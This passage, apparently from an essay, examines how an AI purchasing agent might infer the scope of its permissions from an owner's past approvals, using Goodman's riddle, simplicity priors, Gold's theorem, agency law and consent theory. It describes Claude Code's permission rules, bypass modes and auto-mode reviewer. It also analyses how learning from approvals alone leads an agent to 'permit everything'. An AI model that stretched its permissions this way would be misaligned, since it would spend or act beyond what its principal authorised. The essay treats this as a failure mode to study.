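Goodman accepted the corresponding result about colours, that "all things are green" is projectible if all the evidence consists of green things. In science this does little harm, because anyone who looks around soon sees something that isn't green. In an approval record, the equivalent is a refusal, and many records contain few or none.

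The result changes if the agent also considers rules about what is permitted *only* under some condition. "Every permitted payment goes to a listed supplier" also has twelve instances. It conflicts with "every payment under €500 is permitted", because the €450 purchase cannot satisfy both, and their terms are about equally familiar. Both rules become nonprojectible, as does "every payment is permitted". On this reading, the agent again cannot choose between the supplier list and the spending limit. Goodman's test does not determine which kinds of rule an agent should consider, so the agent's designer has to decide.

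A single refusal can rule out many granting rules. Suppose the owner refuses the €450 purchase of refundable software from an unlisted supplier. Her refusal violates the eight granting rules that covered the purchase, including "every payment is permitted". It does not violate "every payment for goods is permitted" or "every non-refundable payment is permitted", because neither covers refundable software. But it is the first instance of the rule "every payment to an unlisted supplier is forbidden". That rule conflicts with eight more granting rules, including the ones for goods and non-refundable payments, and its terms are as familiar as theirs, so all eight become nonprojectible. The remaining 16 granting rules are still projectible, and all of them apply only to listed suppliers.

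| Granting rules | Before the refusal | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Projectible | 32 | 16 |
| Nonprojectible | 0 | 8 |
| Unprojectible (violated) | 0 | 8 |

The refusal still does not limit the amount. "Every payment to a listed supplier is permitted" is among the 16 surviving rules, and it covers €5,000 as well as €50. The refusal also creates a new difficulty if the agent counts dates as a feature. The refused purchase is an instance of "Every payment from 1 June onwards is forbidden", and no approval violates that rule, since all the approvals came earlier. Its terms are ordinary, so it ties with every rule that would permit a payment in June, and the agent has no projectible permission left for that month. Most people would attribute the refusal to the supplier rather than the month because of what they know about business. Entrenchment does not favour either explanation, since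 both use well-entrenched terms.

### Whose usage counts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman's solution makes projectibility depend on the language people use and have used. For permissions, this raises the question of whose language to use. Software engineers, accountants and the owner's family may sort the same purchases differently. An accountant might treat a yearly software licence and a monthly subscription as different kinds of expense, while the owner may call both "software".

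American commercial law ranks different kinds of usage. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute on sales and other commercial transactions, which the US states have enacted with variations. Section 1-303 lets courts use the parties' past conduct and the customs of their trade to interpret an agreement, and to supplement or qualify its terms. Courts must read these sources as consistent with one another whenever that is reasonable. Where it isn't, an earlier item in this list prevails over a later one:

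1. express terms, meaning what the agreement itself provides
2. course of performance, meaning how a party has repeatedly acted under this agreement, when the other party knew about it, could have objected and accepted it
3. course of dealing, meaning how the same parties behaved in earlier transactions, if that fairly shows a common understanding
4. usage of trade, meaning a practice so regular in a place or trade that people are justified in expecting it

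The section concerns commercial agreements and does not directly govern an owner's instructions to her purchasing agent, but its ranking of evidence is reasonable for them too. Evidence about these two people counts for more than evidence about their trade, and an explicit statement counts for more than either. If the owner has said "listed suppliers only", that instruction overrides a custom of making small purchases from any supplier. The twelve approvals resemble a course of performance if she understood what she was approving.

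Under § 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal means by a term, a reasonable interpretation must reflect that meaning. Otherwise, the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the principal in context, taking into account the agent's duty of loyalty. For example, if an agent knows that an owner calls anything up to €1,000 "a small purchase", the agent must interpret the owner's phrase that way, even if other firms use it differently.

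Because a trade usage is a regular way of acting, it can also favour one of two equally familiar terms, which Goodman's count of past projections cannot do. If buyers in the owner's trade normally clear each new supplier with the head of the firm, their practice counts against the small-payment rule, even though "under €500" is as ordinary a phrase as "listed supplier". Goodman did allow for background generalisations of this sort, which he called overhypotheses. However, the Code requires a party who relies on a usage of trade to prove it as a fact. An AI agent may also know general business customs far better than the habits of one firm, but general custom comes last in the legal order of priority.

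### What "always allow" stores

Computer programs need rules stated in exact terms. When a user clicks a button to stop further prompts, the program records a rule in terms its designers have already chosen. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a tool called "Bash" runs shell commands (typed instructions that a computer's operating system carries out), and a saved rule for these commands can take three forms.

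| Form of the saved rule | Example | Commands it covers | Comparable payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Bash | every shell command | any payment |
| Command prefix | Bash(python:*) | every command that begins with "python" | any payment for software |
| Exact command | Bash(npm run build) | that command only | the same payment again |

All three forms fit the approval that led to the rule, but none specifies what the user was trying to do or which files a command could damage. A programmer who approves a Python script that counts the lines in a file probably has in mind something like "commands that only read my files", and neither a tool name nor a prefix can express that. The exact form is safer but saves little effort, because a small change to the command produces another prompt.

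By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written shell rules, and nearly all of them had a broad one. Anthropic reports that the share with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Apart from these handwritten rules, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

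"Commands that begin with python" is becoming a well-entrenched category for permissions. Entrenchment depends on how often people have projected a category, even if the projections turned out badly. An agent that applied Goodman's test to other users' settings files would find the python prefix in very many rules and "commands that only read files" in very few. But people save prefix rules largely because the program offers rules in that form and because they want fewer interruptions, so the popularity of these rules is poor evidence that users would accept everything the rules allow.

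Anthropic does not defer to this usage either. In auto mode, an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions, and the program suspends any saved rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the reviewer. Narrower saved rules still take effect before the review. The program leaves the settings file unchanged, and the broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

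That is hard to reconcile with the legal order, in which express terms come first. A rule a user typed into a settings file looks like an express term. The case for setting it aside is that someone who typed "python" may not have realised how much a Python program can do. A rule saved after a click is even weaker evidence, since the user may have read only the command on the screen and never seen the rule itself.

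### Objections and replies

Howard Kahane's *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) was an early attack, with counterexamples to both the theory as a whole and particular parts he considered vital. Goodman revised the rules with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler in 1970. Andrzej Zabludowski then published a series of objections between 1974 and 1982, and Goodman and Joseph Ullian replied each time, once under the title "Projectibility Unscathed". Dorst calls the attacks ingenious and the rebuttals equally brilliant. Creath, in *A Query on Entrenchment*, also called the defence by Goodman and his associates ingenious, but thought one obstacle to applying the theory remained.

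Under Goodman's definitions, a violated hypothesis cannot override any other, which is a weakness when inferring permissions. Suppose that in April the owner had refused a €300 payment to one listed supplier after a quarrel over a late delivery. That refusal would violate "Every payment under €500 to a listed supplier is permitted", so the hypothesis could no longer override a gerrymandered rival. The agent would need a rule with an exception, such as "listed suppliers other than that one", but nobody has projected that class before. The rival could contain the same exception, so the comparison would be between two classes with no history of projection. Goodman's theory allows some predicates to inherit entrenchment from related ones, and an agent would need something similar here because long records of real decisions usually contain exceptions.

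Another common complaint is that entrenchment is an accident, because people happened to start talking about green things and the habit stuck. Goodman agreed, calling the choice of predicates "chance choices sanctified by habit", but argued that proposals to replace habit with something firmer tacitly rely on it. In 1960 the philosophers Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein suggested that "green" differs from "grue" because a single picture can represent every green thing, whatever the date. A painter needs one pigment for green things but two for grue things. Goodman replied that one picture would be enough for grue too if the painter used black-and-white cross-hatching to stand for it. Anyone who objects that people don't normally represent colours this way is appealing to custom, and so to entrenchment.

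Similarly, in the payments case, a programmer could add a "grue-listed" column to the supplier database in a few minutes, and the agent could check it as quickly as the "listed" column. Ease of checking therefore doesn't make "listed" the better category. The database has only the "listed" column because people at the firm have found a use only for that one. Their reasons for keeping the list would be better evidence than the column's existence, but neither the database nor a count of past uses contains those reasons.

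Dorst uses Goodman's style of argument against entrenchment itself. Entrenchment belongs to classes, so an agent can't measure it without knowing which class people were referring to when they used a word. Everything green that people have pointed at so far has also been grue, so their past uses of "green" are consistent with their having meant grue all along. Similarly, everything the firm's staff said about "listed suppliers" before June is consistent with their having meant grue-listed ones.

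Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Their past sums fit both addition and "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A sceptic asks what fact about the person's past shows that they meant addition by "plus", so that 68 plus 57 should be 125. If they recall a rule about counting marbles, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Dorst concludes that anyone who accepts Goodman's reasons for entrenchment ends up in this paradox, although he leaves open whether we have to accept them.

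This is a serious objection to entrenchment as a foundation for induction, but a much weaker one to an agent's limited use of it. An agent that doubted whether "listed" meant listed would have equal reason to doubt every other word in its instructions, including any clarification from the owner. Agents and owners must assume a shared language to discuss permissions at all, and once they assume one, the agent can use entrenchment to exclude the June-switch rule.

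### Natural kinds, natural properties and a better question

Some philosophers have looked for a basis for projection outside the history of language. The American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that humans share an innate sense of which things are alike, shaped by natural selection. On his account, creatures whose groupings supported good predictions survived, so our groupings now roughly match those that matter in nature. According to Dorst, Goodman replied that natural selection could not have favoured green over grue, because the two differ only over cases that have not yet arisen and have therefore been equally useful so far. Goodman also thought that an innate disposition would have to respond to some feature of green things, and that anyone who could identify that feature would already have solved the riddle.

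His first point is weaker than it looks. Countless predicates like "grue" have switching dates that have already passed, and a creature that relied on them would have made bad predictions. Selection could therefore have worked against switching predicates in general, although extending this to future dates is itself an induction. Even if Quine is right, his theory helps little with the €450 purchase. People may recognize that two red berries are alike through an innate sense of similarity, but that sense evolved before supplier lists and refund terms existed.

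David Lewis, another American philosopher, held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone says or thinks. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other. He also used naturalness to explain meaning. When several interpretations fit what people say and do, the better one, other things being equal, is the one on which their thoughts are about more natural properties. This would answer the sceptic about "green" and "plus", and it gives an agent a reason to read "listed supplier" in its ordinary sense, since grue-listing is a more artificial grouping.

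But being on a firm's list is hardly a natural property, and neither is costing less than €500. Lewis's theory gives no clear ranking between them, and it may rank the plain category "payment" above both, which leads back to the any-payment rule. An agent also has to know which properties are natural. Titelbaum generalises Goodman's result to any procedure for detecting which hypothesis a body of evidence favours. If evidence alone cannot identify these properties, the agent needs another source of knowledge about them, and for permissions the obvious source is the principal.

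The philosopher Frank Jackson suggested a condition that helps more with over-broad rules. As Dorst explains it, suppose every F in the evidence was both G and H. If we know that they would not have been G without being H, the evidence does not support projecting "all F are G" to things that are not H. Jackson used this against "grue". The emeralds examined so far are grue, but if nobody had examined them before the switching date, they would still have been green and so would not have been grue.

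In the owner's record, F is "payment under €500", G is "approved" and H is "made to a listed supplier". If the agent knows that she would have refused the same twelve payments had they gone to unlisted suppliers, it should not extend the small-payment rule to the June purchase. If she would have approved them anyway, the supplier list is no reason not to extend it. Jackson's condition can therefore decide between two equally entrenched rules, but only if the agent knows how she would have treated unlisted suppliers, which the twelve approvals do not show.

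Dorst applies Goodman's usual reply here too. To decide what would have happened to the emeralds, we have to judge which imaginary situations are most similar to the actual one, and a person who grew up with "grue" might judge similarity differently. For the payments, the imaginary situation concerns the owner's own decisions, so the agent can find out more directly by asking her what she would have done.

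## Choosing the simplest rule that fits

When two rules use equally familiar terms, an agent might choose between them by their length. Fix a language for writing rules, and let the length of a rule be the number of symbols in the shortest text that states it in that language. The proposal is then:

choose the shortest rule among those that give the principal's actual answer to every act in the approval record

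Choosing the simplest rule that fits is a version of Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer simpler explanations. It works better than entrenchment for unfamiliar exceptions such as "listed suppliers other than that one". If simplicity is measured by length, the exception adds only a few symbols to a rule, and a rival with the same exception and an arbitrary switch is longer still.

The proposal also narrows down the 8,192 rules that fit the twelve payments. With 16 kinds of act, any rule can be written in sixteen binary digits (bits), one yes or no for each kind. Only 255 strings have fewer than eight bits, so at least 7,937 of the 8,192 rules need descriptions of eight bits or more. Which rules get the shorter descriptions depends on the language used to describe them.

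### The fewest rules that reproduce past decisions

Li and colleagues use a form of this idea in ConLeash, their program for turning a user's answers into reusable rules. Saving each answer as a rule of its own would spare the user few prompts, as with the exact-command rules in Claude Code. They therefore describe an ideal set of rules as the solution to an optimisation problem:

minimise O(π), provided that π decides every past request as before and enforces the newest decision

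Here π is a set of rules and O is any measure of π that we want to minimize. If O counts the rules, the solution is the smallest set that reproduces the user's past decisions. Suppose the user has approved access to /src/a.c and /src/b.c. Two rules, one for each file, reproduce those approvals, but a single rule for the folder /src/ does too, so the folder rule is chosen. Li and colleagues expect merging rules in this way to converge on what the user has in mind.

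Counting rules does not explain why the merging should stop at /src/. A single rule for the whole disk reproduces the same two approvals. If the user next approves a file in /docs/, separate rules for the two folders would make two rules instead of one, so choosing the fewest rules would open the whole disk. A refusal would block that merger, because the new set of rules must reproduce refusals too. In practice, ConLeash only approximates the ideal. It offers a few possible scopes, and the user sets the limit by choosing one.

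### Payment terms and tool-call terms

The firm's record shows how much the choice of language matters. We can measure a rule's length by counting its conditions. In the language of payment terms, a condition can mention any of the four features used earlier, or whether the payment is made before 1 June.

The agent's software may describe the same payments differently. Suppose the agent pays by sending a command whose only fields are an account number, an amount and a date. The command does not show what the firm is buying or whether the supplier is listed. If the firm's list has 40 suppliers, a rule about listed suppliers must name 40 account numbers.

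| Rule | Conditions in payment terms | Conditions in tool-call terms |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 0 | 0 |
| Any payment under €500 (small-payment rule) | 1 | 1 |
| Any payment to a listed supplier | 1 | 40 |
| Payments under €500 to listed suppliers (listed-supplier rule) | 2 | 41 |
| Narrow rule | 4 | cannot be written |
| June-switch rule | 5 | 83 |

The rules "any payment under €500" and "any payment to a listed supplier" are equally short when written in terms of payments, but the supplier rule is forty times as long when written in terms of tool calls. A different program could reverse this if it had one command for paying saved accounts and another for new ones, and recorded amounts in each supplier's currency. The supplier rule would then need only one condition, while the €500 rule would need one for every currency.

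Bookkeepers and payment software use both of these vocabularies every day, so neither is as easy to dismiss as grue, which nobody uses in ordinary speech. An agent that picked the shortest rule could end up with either a supplier rule or a spending limit, depending on how a programmer had arranged the commands.

The agent could define "listed" once and then use the word instead of repeating the 40 account numbers. The definition adds the same length however many rules use it. Defenders of simplicity rely on a theorem about computer programs that generalises this observation.

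### The invariance theorem and a short record

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Write K<sub>U</sub>(x) for the complexity of the string x on a computer U. The theorem concerns universal computers, which can imitate any other computer if they have a suitable interpreter, a program that translates the other computer's instructions. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x:

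|K<sub>U</sub>(x) − K<sub>V</sub>(x)| ≤ c

This is true because putting an interpreter for V in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program for x on U. K<sub>U</sub>(x) therefore exceeds K<sub>V</sub>(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on x.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats grue in Goodman's riddle as a "small-n effect", meaning that it matters less as theories grow longer. A speaker who has only "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" and "blue" once and then refer back to the definitions, so the awkward vocabulary adds a fixed amount to the length of any theory. The essay concedes that vocabulary could still matter for predicting the colour of emeralds.

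It also matters for the twelve payments, because the record is tiny. Given the acts the agent proposed, the owner's twelve answers take only twelve bits to write down. An interpreter for a practical programming language is likely to take thousands of bits. The theorem therefore allows the length of a rule to differ between two languages by far more than the size of the whole record.

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed turning lengths into probabilities by giving a program of n bits a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>. A rule ten bits shorter than another then starts with 1,024 times the weight. All the surviving rules predict the same twelve approvals, so the record doesn't change their relative weights, which are set by how long each rule is in the chosen language.

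*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) illustrates the difficulty with two Python programs. One prints zeros forever and takes two lines, while the other prints ten zeros and then ones forever and takes six. So someone who has seen ten zeros might conclude that another zero is more likely. But on a "gruesome" computer, with different basic operations, the string that switches has the shorter program. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein 2020) proves a general version. Given any finite set of data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, the hypotheses can be ranked by length in any order by choosing a suitable universal language. The proof only reassigns short codes. For example, a language can use the single symbol "0" for the June-switch rule and still express everything else. No one can pick out the simplest language either, because each language is the simplest by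 its own measure.

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that this is compatible with the invariance theorem. The two complexities per symbol converge if someone first fixes two computers and then examines a longer and longer sequence. But if someone starts with one particular sequence and then chooses the computers, as an agent with twelve approvals does, the difference between the complexities "can be literally anything".

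Defenders of Solomonoff's approach accept the point about short sequences. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some universal computer predicts that continuation. It suggests putting existing knowledge in front of the new data to make the whole sequence long. For the purchasing agent, that knowledge could include years of the firm's invoices and letters. These would probably count against the June-switch rule in any language people actually use. They would help the agent choose between the listed-supplier rule and the small-payment rule only if something in them showed why the owner keeps a list.

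*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests instead that everyone agree on one reference computer. People can then still write in the languages they prefer and translate. The choice of computer matters little if the other computers people care about have short interpreters on the chosen one. But an agreed language is a convention, like Goodman's entrenched vocabulary, and an interpreter that counts as short in this theory may be much longer than twelve bits.

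Another defence is that predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate. Neth points out that Solomonoff's exact probabilities do converge, but no computer can calculate them, and the approximations a computer can calculate do not always converge. Sterkenburg doubts that shortness explains even the method's theoretical success. The same predictors can be defined as weighted mixtures of hypotheses without mentioning program length, and they are reliable because they give some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class.

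There is a more modest reason to prefer short rules when inferring permissions. A person has to remember a rule to follow it, so a rule the owner follows is probably short in her own words. This favours rules about payment terms over rules about account numbers, but it does not favour a rule merely because it is short in the agent's software.

### Why approvals alone lead to "permit everything"

The any-payment rule has no conditions in either column of the table, so no rule can be shorter. It also fits the record, because the owner has refused nothing. An agent that picked the shortest rule would conclude that it may make any payment, including the non-refundable €5,000 purchase from an unknown supplier.

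Changing the language is unlikely to help, because "always yes" is among the shortest programs in ordinary programming languages, although someone could invent a language in which it takes a long one. More approvals do not help either, since a thousand would fit the any-payment rule as well as twelve do. In ordinary vocabulary, a preference for short rules therefore disfavours gerrymandered rules but favours over-broad ones.

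### The size principle

The record seems to count against the any-payment rule. If the owner permits any payment, it is odd that all twelve were small and went to listed suppliers. Cognitive scientists who study how people generalise from examples call the reasoning behind this reaction the size principle. For example, a teacher who illustrates an idea with the numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64 is probably teaching powers of two rather than even numbers, because four random even numbers would hardly ever all be powers of two.

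To apply the principle to the payments, assume that the 16 kinds of act are equally common and that something drew the twelve cases at random from whatever the owner's rule permits. If the rule permits k kinds, each case had a chance of 1/k of being the kind it was:

chance of the twelve cases = (1/k)<sup>12</sup>

The listed-supplier rule permits 4 of the 16 kinds, and the any-payment rule permits all 16. The ratio of the two chances is (16/4)<sup>12</sup>, or 4<sup>12</sup>. Under these assumptions, the record favours the listed-supplier rule over the any-payment rule by about 16.8 million to one, and over the small-payment rule, which permits 8 kinds, by 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, to one.

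An agent that used the size principle alone would err in the other direction, always choosing the rule that permits nothing new. The narrow rule permits only the three kinds already in the record, so the size principle favors it over the listed-supplier rule by (4/3)<sup>12</sup>, about 32 to one. A sensible calculation combines size with length. Suppose each condition in a rule adds 4 bits to its length, and the chance of the twelve cases is also expressed in bits, so that every extra bit halves a rule's weight.

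| Rule | Kinds permitted | Bits for the rule | Bits for the twelve cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-payment | 16 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Small-payment | 8 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Listed-supplier | 4 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Narrow | 3 | 16 | 19 | 35 |

The listed-supplier rule has the lowest total. Its total is 3 bits lower than the narrow rule's (odds of about 8 to one) and 8 bits lower than the small-payment rule's (256 to one), so the agent should not expect approval for the June purchase. After about twenty approvals of the same three kinds, the narrow rule has a lower total than the listed-supplier rule, because the continued absence of non-refundable goods starts to look like more than chance.

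The result still depends on the language used to write the rules. In tool-call terms, the listed-supplier rule has 41 conditions. At the same four bits per condition, these take 164 bits, and the rule's total rises to 188 bits. The small-payment rule then has the lowest total, and it permits the June purchase.

Size also gives no reason to prefer the listed-supplier rule to the June-switch rule. Once the date is a feature, there are 32 kinds of act and each rule permits 8 of them, so the random-draw calculation supports both equally. The only mark against the June-switch rule is that it is longer, which is true only in a vocabulary without "grue-listed".

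### Who chose the twelve payments

The ratio of 16.8 million to one assumes that the owner's rule determined which cases appeared. In the firm, the agent chose what to propose and the owner only answered. If the agent would have proposed the same twelve payments whatever the owner's rule was, she would have approved them all under either rule, and the ratio is one to one. The twelve cases then add no bits to either rule's total, so the any-payment rule again has the lowest total.

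An agent that applied the size principle anyway would treat its own habits, such as searching only among listed suppliers, as evidence of the owner's wishes.

Mixed cases are common. Suppose the owner asked for six of the payments and the agent suggested the other six. If her requests were random draws from what she permits, those six would favour the listed-supplier rule over the any-payment rule by 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096 to one, and the agent's six would add nothing. To make this calculation possible, an approval record has to show who suggested each act, as well as the act and the answer.

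Even the owner's requests are unlikely to be random draws from equally common kinds. People ask for what they need, which is usually a small part of what they would allow. If 90% of what the firm needs is payments under €500 to listed suppliers, an owner who permits everything will request twelve such payments in a row about 28% of the time. The likelihood ratio between the two rules then falls from 16.8 million to about 3.5.

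### Learning from approvals that never stop

A theorem that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 limits how far a long record can replace these assumptions. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a simple version. A "language" is any set of strings, and a learner sees an endless series of examples from one language. The series includes every string in the language at least once. After each example, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

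Gold showed that for some collections of languages, no learner can succeed on every language in the collection. One such collection has an endless chain of languages, each containing the previous one and more, plus a language that contains everything in the chain. Spending limits have this structure if the possible rules are "up to €500", "up to €1,000", "up to €1,500" and so on without end, plus "any amount". Suppose the agent sees only approvals.

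1. Show the agent approved payments of up to €500 until it settles on that limit.
2. Add approved payments of up to €1,000 until it settles on the new limit, and continue in the same way.
3. If the agent keeps raising its guess forever, it never settles, although the approvals fit "any amount".
4. If it stops at some limit, it is wrong when the next limit up is the true one.
5. If it jumps to "any amount", it does so after a finite number of approvals, all of which fit some definite limit, and it is wrong when that limit is the true one.

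Johnson stresses that the theorem applies to learners with every kind of bias, a point several earlier writers had missed. A preference for short rules or small ones affects which mistakes the agent makes, but no preference prevents them all.

A real firm has a largest possible payment, so an agent can work with a finite list of rules. In principle, the agent can then eventually find the right rule, but there is no guarantee of when. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, compare the language of all strings with the language of strings of even length. A learner can guess "even length" until a string of odd length appears and then switch, and it will end up right either way. But after any number of even-length strings, the next might be odd. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), a paper on the limits of machine learning, makes the stronger claim that without negative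 examples, a learner cannot tell a language from a larger one that contains it. For a single pair of languages, this is true at every finite stage but not in the limit.

Gold assumed that every member of the language eventually appears among the learner's examples, but the purchasing agent has no such guarantee. If it guesses "listed suppliers only" and proposes only payments that fit this guess, it will never see an approved payment to an unlisted supplier. Its mistake can then last forever, even if the owner would gladly approve such a payment.

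Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that a learner that cannot identify a language can still learn to produce new members of it, for every collection of languages that could be set out in a numbered list. *Why Code, Why Now* gives the example of a program that writes Python code, which needs to keep writing valid programs but does not need to recover Python's full grammar. However, the learner may draw its output from an ever narrower part of the language.

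An agent can likewise act within its permissions without knowing where they end. The narrow, listed-supplier, small-payment and any-payment rules form a chain, each permitting everything the one before it permits. If one of these four is the owner's rule, any payment that the narrow rule permits is safe. This works only after the agent has excluded gerrymandered rules. If the June-switch rule is still a candidate, there is no June payment that all the candidates permit. Even without such rules, the agent still does not know whether it may make the €450 purchase from the unlisted supplier, because the narrow rule does not permit it.

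### What refusals add

Refusals remove the obstacle that Gold found. An agent can list all the candidate rules in some order and always guess the first one that fits the record so far. Johnson notes that Gold used this method, which Gold called identification by enumeration, to show that learners can succeed with some collections. If the agent eventually sees every act together with the owner's answer, each wrong rule ahead of the correct one will fail, because the owner will either refuse an act that the rule permits or approve one that it forbids.

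If the agent lists the rules from shortest to longest, this method is the same as choosing the shortest rule that fits. With enough approvals and refusals, it reaches the correct rule whatever language the agent started with, although this may take a long time if the language is poor. With approvals alone, it starts at "permit everything" and stays there.

In the firm's case, two refusals would eliminate overly broad rules that no number of approvals could. If the owner refused the €450 purchase, the shortest remaining rule stated in terms of payments would be "any payment to a listed supplier", which still has no limit on the amount. If the owner then refused a €5,000 payment for refundable software from a listed supplier, that broader rule would fail too, and the listed-supplier rule would be the shortest left apart from "payments before 1 June". One approved payment in June would eliminate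 the rule about the date.

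## Asking the principal to state the categories

An agent that prefers familiar terms or short rules is still guessing which category the owner had in mind. The owner could name it instead. Suppose that at the end of May she tells the agent, "You can make payments under €500 to listed suppliers, and nothing else." That settles whether each of the 16 kinds of act is allowed, so only one of the 8,192 rules that fit the record remains. An answer about one new payment would only have halved the number, and the agent would have needed 13 such answers to learn as much.

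A looser statement leaves more kinds of act undecided. "You can buy software under €500" permits refundable and non-refundable software from unlisted suppliers, two kinds that the record left open. Eleven kinds remain open, so 2<sup>11</sup> (2,048) rules still fit. But the statement does answer the agent's question about the June purchase, if the owner meant to include unlisted suppliers.

A general statement also holds up better than a list of approvals when the agent considers more features. Once the agent counted the date of payment as a feature, the twelve approvals were no longer evidence about June. The owner's sentence about listed suppliers contains no date, so in its ordinary sense it applies in June as it did in May. Philosophers who write about the scope of consent discuss how far the ordinary sense of a permission extends.

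### What fixes the scope of a stated permission

The scope of a person's consent is the range of acts it permits. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) argues that certain evidence about how to interpret the consent determines this range. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, explains the three views of what determines scope that the book compares, using the example of whether a friend she lets stay in her summer home may bring a dog.

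- On the intention account, the friend may bring the dog if Woodard intends to permit it.
- On the successful communication account, she must intend to permit it and the friend must also correctly understand that she does.
- On the evidence account, which Dougherty defends, the friend may bring the dog if the evidence gives enough support to reading her consent that way.

Suppose the owner tells her agent "You can buy software under €500" while thinking only of the suppliers on her list. The June purchase falls outside her permission on the first two accounts, because she did not intend to include it. On the third account, whether she permitted it depends on how the agent could reasonably interpret her words, given the twelve earlier payments and whatever else it knows about the firm.

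Dougherty argues against relying on intention largely from cases in which the person consenting is mistaken. In Woodard's version, she says "Please, bring your dog!" believing the dog is a golden retriever, when it is a Labrador. She seems to have consented to the Labrador's visit even though she never meant to permit it, and even if she privately wanted no Labradors in the house. By the same reasoning, an owner who tells an agent it may buy "software" while picturing accounting programs has also permitted it to buy a drawing program.

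Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes Dougherty's full principle. Applied to the firm, an act falls within the scope of the owner's consent at a given time if and only if:

1. she has consented and has not since withdrawn her consent
2. the reliable evidence available to the agent sufficiently supports the reading that she intends her words or conduct to apply to this act
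3. the reliable evidence that the agent would have after making the enquiries it ought to make also sufficiently supports that reading

Dougherty calls evidence reliable if both sides must reasonably accept that it bears on the interpretation. How much support is sufficient depends on how much harm a misunderstanding would do. He gives no type of evidence automatic priority, whereas commercial law puts express terms first.

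Ichikawa thinks Dougherty's principle wrongly makes a duty to check part of the consent itself. A patient with limited English agrees to a procedure, and the doctor is unsure whether the patient means to accept a biopsy. The doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks and becomes confident that the patient does. Ichikawa finds it strange that, on Dougherty's principle, the consent covers the biopsy only after this research, although the patient did nothing in between. He would rather say that the patient consented from the start and that the doctor had a separate duty to make sure, so a doctor who skips the check treats the patient carelessly but does not operate without consent.

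On either view, an agent that is unsure about the June purchase should contact the owner. The views differ only about an agent that buys without checking and then learns that the owner had meant to include unlisted suppliers. Dougherty's principle implies that the agent acted without permission, while Ichikawa would say that it had permission but took a reckless chance.

Woodard's complaint is more practical. To apply the principle, an agent must judge which evidence the owner would have to accept, estimate the burden of further enquiry, and combine custom, context, history and personality into one verdict. Few people could do this reliably, and Woodard doubts that the principle would help two people who already disagree. But the principle may require the agent to ask the owner, whose reply would usually make the rest of the calculation unnecessary.

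The main rival view bases the scope of consent mainly on the principal's intentions. Manson, in an entry also called *The Scope of Consent*, imagines a patient who lets a clinician take blood with a syringe that, unknown to the patient, comes from Scotland. The patient cannot have intended to permit the use of a Scottish syringe. If consent covered only what the principal specifically intended, almost nothing would be permitted, as with O'Neill's point about unmentioned details.

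Manson's solution is that background norms determine which descriptions matter. Piercing someone's skin without their consent is wrong, but using Scottish goods without their consent is not. The patient therefore has to know about the needle and intend to permit it, but doesn't have to know whether any of the goods used are Scottish. The norms of a firm work similarly. Spending the firm's money requires the owner's permission, but doing it on a Tuesday requires no separate permission, so her permission covers Tuesday payments even if she never thought about weekdays.

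People can also make a detail matter by mentioning it. A patient with a phobia of Scottish things can forbid Scottish syringes, and the clinician then has to check where each syringe was made. Philosophers disagree about a patient who has the phobia, could easily mention it and says nothing. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that consent is a state of mind and that words are only evidence of it. On that kind of view, a clinician who uses the Scottish syringe wrongs the patient but may be blameless. Others compare consent to a promise, which binds a person to what they declared, regardless of any conditions they kept to themselves. They conclude that the clinician does nothing wrong.

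Manson leaves that dispute open. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, doubts that more examples will settle whether consent requires outward behaviour, because philosophers' intuitions about the existing ones conflict. He argues that it does, but adds that acting without someone's expressed consent is much worse if it also goes against their will. A firm's owner would probably agree, since she has less to complain about if the agent buys something she wanted but never authorised than if it buys something she would have refused.

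An agent deciding what to do next cannot observe the owner's intentions, so it has to rely on her words, her conduct and its knowledge of the firm, even if Alexander is right about what consent is. The theories of consent matter more afterwards, when someone has to decide who was at fault.

Manson also describes a conversational norm that helps with gerrymandered readings. People who depart from what others would normally assume ought to say so. A customer who asks for five red apples need not add that pictures of apples won't do, but one who wants tiny apples should mention it. An owner who gave "listed suppliers" its June-switch meaning without saying so would be breaking this norm badly, so the agent can set that reading aside without counting how often anyone has used the phrase. The norm is less useful against over-broad readings, because the owner cannot mention a limit that has not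 occurred to her.

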